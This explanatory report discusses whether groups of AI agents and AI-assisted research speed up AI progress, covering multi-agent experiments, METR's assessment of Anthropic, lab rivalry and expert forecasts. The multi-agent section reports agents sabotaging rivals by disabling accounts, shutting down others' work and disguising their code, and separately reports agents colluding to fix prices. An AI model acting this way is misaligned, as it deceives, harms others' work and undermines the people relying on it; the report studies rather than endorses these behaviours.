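Some work becomes harder to coordinate as a team grows. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes an experiment in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

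Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of code changes made it into the finished program, and the drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of its changes. All the games were bad, so better coordination did not make up for poor judgment about what makes a game fun.

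Identical agents also tend to duplicate work. When 30 copies of a model started on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their first branch of the code. In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

These results may improve as companies train agents to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts more of this training, because dividing the work helps more on longer tasks. If the training succeeds, λ could rise from one generation of AI to the next, so measurements on current models may underestimate λ for later ones.

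### Faster research and better research

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes results from Anthropic in which adding agents affected speed and quality differently. Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when going from one agent to 10, and adding agents beyond 10 helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

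This is the pattern Naam describes, but λ also measures gains in speed. Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to economists' estimates for human teams. On that estimate, 100 agents would finish a task 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Large groups would be inefficient, but no more so than in many existing models of an intelligence explosion.

Understanding AI also argues that faster agents can lead to more capable ones in AI research. Finishing experiments sooner doesn't make the agents more intelligent, but the next model arrives earlier. The gain depends on how long the experiments take. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, does not expect AI research to speed up 100-fold any time soon but does not rule out a threefold speedup. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of an interview, Brown thinks mathematics depends mostly on thinking,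 while AI researchers must train models and wait for results, often one step at a time.

Naam points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The extra tokens may have improved the choice of experiments or been used for other work, so these figures don't give a value for λ. But they show that counting tokens or agents can greatly exaggerate the amount of additional research.

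### The Navier–Stokes run

The most famous result from a large group of agents is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The problem is whether, under the standard equations of fluid flow, motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

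OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and another 17 hours of work produced a version a computer could check. The effort used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Patel compared this amount of thinking to about 4,000 years of full-time work by one person.

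But OpenAI reports no run of the same model with fewer agents, so nobody knows how much the large number contributed. Several other things could explain the success:

- The model was new and, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company switched the agents to a further trained version during the run.
- A separate group had just solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave its solution to the Navier–Stokes agents.
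- OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one, encouraged different approaches, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The related problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. A group about a hundredth of the size could therefore produce a major result, although the two problems differ too much for a direct comparison. If Ord's range for λ applied to this model and to 10,000 agents, the larger group would have been roughly 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years, assuming it could have found the proof at all.

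A proper comparison would repeat the run with the same model and hints but with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, several times each, because a small group might succeed by luck. This would be expensive, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the original run at "millions of dollars". Understanding AI reports that Brown had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave most of the credit to the model and less than 10% to using many agents.

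In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their methods as fully as experimental scientists do, including the prompts, their dates and the training data. OpenAI's account gives some of this information, and the company says it offered to show its prompts to two mathematicians working on similar problems. Even complete documentation would not replace a comparison run, but it would let others attempt one.

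OpenAI compared many agents with one in a study of mouse brain cells. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that thousands of agents each studied the effects of disrupting one gene. They finished in 32 minutes, and experts who did not know which system had written each report preferred the group's 75% of the time. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 references, while the group cited more than 700. But this job was easy to divide, because an agent could study one gene without waiting for the others. The Navier–Stokes proof required agents to build on each other's ideas, which is closer to the kind of breakthrough Naam thinks self-improvement may need.

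### Debate inside a single model

A single model may benefit from simulating a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by James Evans, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and three colleagues, studied models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering. In their summary of the study, Evans and colleagues say this reasoning often resembles a discussion among people with different views, who raise questions, disagree, check each other and reach a compromise. They tested whether this conversational style helped by prompting and strengthening it, and concluded that it accounts for the models' better performance on hard problems.

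Nobody had trained these models to debate. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its conversational behaviour still increases, which suggests that considering objections is useful. But strengthening this behaviour may also make the model check its work more often, which could explain some of the improvement even without any real difference in viewpoint.

Separate agents may each know something the others don't, a problem that an internal debate avoids. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

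*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that human groups can be either more intelligent or more stupid than their members, and that there is no reason to expect only the first effect from AI agents. Anthropic's result is an example, though the score of its best model suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

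### Self-play and evolutionary arms races

Competition has produced strong results in machine learning without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and random moves. During each game, it searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network had suggested. It then trained the network to predict those moves and the winner of the game. Each improvement to the network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games of this training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

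AlphaGo Zero's self-play was a real but narrow feedback loop. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games never became too easy, and the rules of Go always determined the winner. But people had designed the learning method, and the program could not improve that method by playing Go.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that only learns to beat its latest opponent may keep switching among the three. Training against a collection of past opponents helps prevent this.

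*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used that method to study an arms race between programs written by a language model. The programs competed in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The last one running wins. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

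The experiment begins with one warrior. A language model writes and edits others until one beats it. In each later round, a new warrior competes against all the previous winners at once. During each round, the system keeps the best warrior it has found for each pattern of behaviour, even if that warrior is weak overall, because later edits may turn it into a strong one.

Kumar and colleagues tested the AI-written warriors against 294 written by people. After a single round of training, a typical AI-written warrior beat only about 28% of them, because it had specialised in defeating its one training opponent. However, 283 of the 294 lost to or drew with at least one of these specialists. With more rounds, individual warriors got better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Competition therefore raised general skill within the game, and keeping the old opponents helped prevent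 the arms race from falling into repeating cycles.

The pressure to change still weakened over time. A new winner is half of the opposition when there are two opponents but only a twentieth when there are 20, so each round changes the contest less than the last. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if competition were driving them towards one good general strategy. Successful competition may therefore remove the differences between rivals, which is a problem for the idea that they speed each other up by trying different things.

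The experiment also produced better warriors without improving the language model that wrote them. A second singularity would require competition to produce better designers.

### From games to AI research

In both Go and Core War, a computer can quickly and reliably determine the winner. In Core War, it can run a battle, see which program survives and use the result to choose the next change. Some AI research offers similar contests, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents could compete for as long as there was room for improvement.

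Other research often has no clear winner. For example, a new training method may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and finding out may take months. If two agents compete to propose the best research project, a judge has to choose between them, and the agents may learn to please the judge without proposing better projects. Current AI would be a poor judge, since Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing when Baig and colleagues had it compare research proposals.

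A stronger opponent is also useful in Go because beating it requires playing better. In AI research, much of the difficulty is finding out how learning works, and a rival's progress does not necessarily lead to a better experiment. Computer security is more like Go, because attackers and defenders respond directly to each other's improvements and can often check whether an attack succeeds. Competition may therefore speed up some abilities long before it speeds up the improvement of AI as a whole.

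### How independent the agents were

Most of these experiments used copies of one model working for one owner. The separate teams in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not see each other's work, but they all had the same goal. The Core War programs tried to destroy each other, but the same language model wrote them all and the researchers supplied all their computing power. None of the experiments gave rival systems separate resources to invest in improving themselves, which a second singularity would require.

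Anthropic came somewhat closer by giving three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew the others existed. Over four hours, the agents usually assumed the others were interfering on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

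The outcome depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, though sometimes only after one copy had locked out the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In these conflicts, the agents spent their effort attacking each other and defending themselves instead of writing the program they were assigned. This is one way rivalry could slow progress after superintelligence.

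Rival agents can also stop competing when competition would be useful. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to fix prices almost immediately. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. AI systems with separate owners might likewise all slow their research without making an agreement, especially if they reasoned in the same way.

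## What has been observed inside and between AI companies

AI companies already use each new model to help build the next one, on a scale that outside researchers can't afford to reproduce. Their records are the best evidence of how strong the self-improvement loop is in practice. Competition between these companies is the closest thing to a real test of whether rivals speed each other up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

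The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

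The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The result also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. An earlier Anthropic document had given an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without these models, one could still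 see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez summarises part of METR's reasoning for its guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it lasted. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

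Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

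The amount of code is also a poor measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, and that Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain. Commenting on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about this figure, a reader considers the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. If researchers had spent half their time on code and AI made coding instant, they could do twice as much other work, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that other work doesn't limit useful code so strictly or that much of the extra code adds little.

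Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

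The published scores are therefore fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but its size is uncertain. The 80% figure is based on METR's judgment. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, so the estimate could be too low.

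### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez notes that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

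In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. A private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), although Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

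METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An Associated Press report published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

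Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, which the policy allows because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

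Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. However, METR's standard differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared current progress with the average rate over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest rate the company had sustained. If progress was uneven over those months, twice the average rate would be less than twice the fastest rate.

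### Telling computing power and AI assistance apart

More computing power and more help from AI can both make models improve faster, and test scores alone can't show how much each contributed. Companies use training compute to build models and research compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

Training compute is easier to rule out as a cause. Anthropic had been increasing it for years, so the old trend already included the effect of that increase. Only a faster increase could have made the trend steeper, and METR is confident that the increase did not speed up.

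A single large model can still produce a misleading jump in scores. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. If faster research had caused the whole jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Mythos reportedly belonged to a larger class of model, which is a simpler explanation. The newer unreleased models are better evidence of lasting acceleration because several of them fit the steeper trend.

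Research compute is harder to rule out. Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress on its own. Suppose better methods and more training compute each supplied half of past progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

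Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, and assumes that labour and research compute contribute equally to finding better methods. If research compute follows its earlier trend, effective labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, but those polls are too weak to confirm it.

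The required help from AI is much smaller if research compute also grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The table applies this formula to a threefold speedup. The multiples are relative to what Anthropic would have had if the old trends had continued.

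| Cause of the speedup | Effective labour | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance only | 7.4 times | unchanged |
| Both in equal proportion | 3 times | 3 times |
| Research compute only | unchanged | 11.5 times |

All three rows produce the same rate of progress. Finding out which is closest to the truth requires knowing how much computing power Anthropic spent on experiments, and when.

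Tadepalli argues that the middle row is the natural one. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company that wants the most progress for its money should buy more research compute as well. The formula then gives labour 55% of the credit and research compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI assistance, 36% to research compute and the rest to other causes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits this account.

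The calculation assumes that the price of computing power doesn't keep rising as Anthropic buys more. If chips become scarce, the company will buy fewer and AI's share of the credit will rise. Tadepalli finds that for AI's share to reach 80%, either the cost of additional computing power would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment a year into the acceleration. Tadepalli considers the second possibility very unlikely.

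METR may already have allowed for some of this in evidence that Anthropic removed. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them easy to set up, AI also caused the part of the acceleration that came through research compute. But that part needed more chips, so Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for a software-only explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

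*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

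A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Mathur (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google intended to keep people overseeing the process. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

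Both accounts could be true. AI could be a major cause of progress without speeding it up, if the extra research effort only made up for ideas getting harder to find. Google might also have sped up after October, but an index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, especially one made by an executive competing for customers and staff.

Figures for AI-written code are also inconclusive. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share had risen from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also described a complex code migration that AI agents and developers completed six times faster than was possible a year before. But AI can write three-quarters of the code while people still make the decisions behind nearly all of it. A migration also has a known end point, which makes it one of the kinds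 of work AI does best.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of research tasks AI agents complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research.

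The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. By a rough estimate using Greenblatt's formula, a team that loses 40% of its labour works at 76% of its former speed, so agents worth that sacrifice make research about 32% faster. A 30% loss of computing power implies a gain of only 17%. Both gains are far below a doubling, though the researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on slightly older agents.

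Their spending suggests a higher value. At public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest 10% of users each used at least $23,000 a day. But OpenAI does not pay public prices for its own models, and high use does not show how much each extra dollar adds.

### What the public index shows

Independent test scores provide a check on what the companies report. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. It put the record above the trend, but it would take results from several models to establish that the trend has changed.

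Progress on the index has accelerated before. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% that October. Both accelerations came around the time companies began training reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these models improved two to three times as fast as others on three of its four measures, and found no acceleration on the fourth.

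People invented the methods behind reasoning models when AI did little research, so the rate of progress can nearly double without much self-improvement. The size of the acceleration in 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop. Evidence that AI is the cause has to come from inside the companies.

### Rivalry between companies

Leading AI companies compete for customers, staff and chips while also learning from each other, which makes them the nearest real example of rivals that might speed each other up. But people run these companies and decide what to publish, when to release a model and whether to trust a competitor. Independent AI systems might make these choices faster or quite differently. There is also no single company with the whole industry's resources to compare them with.

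How quickly others catch up gives some idea of how fast discoveries spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. It was the best model whose weights, the numbers that make up the finished network, anyone could download. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of this kind, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

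At 14 points a year, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points on the index. If the leaders improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would grow to seven points. These figures compare only public models. Anthropic had at least three unreleased models that were better than anything it sold, so followers were further behind its research than behind its public models.

A short lag could come from copying, which is a spillover, or from independent discovery, which duplicates work. The lag can't show how much of each is happening, but knowledge can pass between companies in several known ways.

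Published research is the oldest way ideas spread between AI companies. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Staff also take what they know to new employers or start their own companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021.

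A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation transfers abilities but not the methods that produced them. Rivals can speed each other up only if discoveries also reach the leader. The leader learns nothing from distillation, so it helps followers catch up without necessarily speeding up progress at the frontier.

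The Decoder, citing *Business Insider*, reports that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic improves the tool, it may also speed up research at a direct competitor. This is a real example of the links between developers in Burtsev's network, though nobody has measured how strong this link is.

The two leading American companies sometimes duplicate each other's work almost exactly. On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes the two releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Once one company had a proof, the other gained little from producing a second, except to show that it could. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and hurried to publish it.

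The near tie shows how evenly matched the companies were. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly the same score. If every company gained equally from the others' discoveries, they should all speed up together. METR's figure was 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic alone, which suggests that some of Anthropic's speedup had not spread, unless the gap comes from differences in how the companies tune their models to tests.

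### How competition changes effort and secrecy

Competition also affects how hard companies work. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But frequent releases do not necessarily mean fast research. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* points out that the four models serve different purposes, and a company can divide the same amount of progress into more releases.

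Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that people were prepared to switch platforms when they saw a better alternative. If customers switch that easily, a company that falls behind can quickly lose income, so companies have a strong reason to keep up. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, after raising its plans in July from $190 billion. When rivals each buy more chips, the industry's total resources grow, whereas most arguments about rivalry after superintelligence assume a fixed total.

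Rising revenue pays for part of this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company's own growth did. Progress on an index of the best AI models can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

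Competition also makes companies more secretive. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals from METR's report, writing that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently believed that rivals could use its discoveries. Its secrecy may force them to spend research effort finding the same methods, and it leaves the public less able to judge how fast the whole industry is moving.

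### Attempts to slow down

Companies can also try to hold each other back. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it.

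Anthropic then acted alone. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

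The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can have better methods in January than it would have had in November. The other companies can also keep training. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows down, the other two reduce their effort only partly.

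The 14-day wait affects the self-improvement loop more directly, because it adds to the generation time. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training one to two months apart. At that rate, two extra weeks would lengthen each interval by roughly a quarter to a half if all research stopped during the wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the actual delay is likely to be smaller.

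Slowing down together would have a larger effect, but it carries legal risks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit does not establish that there was an agreement, and it was filed before Anthropic's delay.

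Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the law is clearer, a company can safely delay its own models but takes a legal risk if it makes the delay conditional on its rivals doing the same.

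## Forecasts and expert opinion

The records of AI companies cover only the past few years, so forecasts depend heavily on judgement. Researchers have collected opinions in surveys and interviews, and several people who follow AI closely have published forecasts with dates. Many of them changed their minds during 2026.

### What AI researchers expect

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an early survey of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. One question presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought it quite likely that this argument was broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half the respondents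 therefore gave the argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct.

The question is about technology in general, so someone who expected AI software to improve explosively while factories and drug trials lagged behind could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

The survey also asked what would happen after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

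*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports similar answers about the same argument from a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Expected dates had changed much more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, a nearly identical milestone, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. For all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away among researchers asked to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

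*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a newer study that covers far fewer people in more depth. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth and eventually needing no human help.

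Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, or people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join these companies.

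Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Later experiments with AI agents had similar results.

The definition makes it unclear what the participants agreed on, because exponential growth is not necessarily runaway growth. A researcher could accept the definition while expecting only steady growth at a higher rate.

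None of these studies covered whether progress would accelerate again after superintelligence, or whether rival AI systems would speed each other up. The 2017 question about technological progress comes closest to the first issue, but it concerned progress after human-level AI. The interviews covered rivalry between companies. In 12 of them, participants suggested that a company would keep its best research AI to itself because releasing it would help competitors. In three, participants thought such secrecy would fail because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. If companies do keep their best research AI to themselves, they will share less as it improves, which would weaken one of the main ways rivals could speed each other up.

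### Patel, Erdil and Clark

On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. He changed his position in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030.

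Patel's reasons include METR's report on Anthropic and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The main reason is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. AI has mostly solved well-defined problems instead of inventing new theories, which limits its value to mathematicians because they want to understand their subject. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so Patel thinks the same skill is more valuable to them. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent AI system that was good at connecting known ideas might have found it sooner.

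The comparison with mathematics is weakest where answers are slow to check, as they often are for new training methods. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

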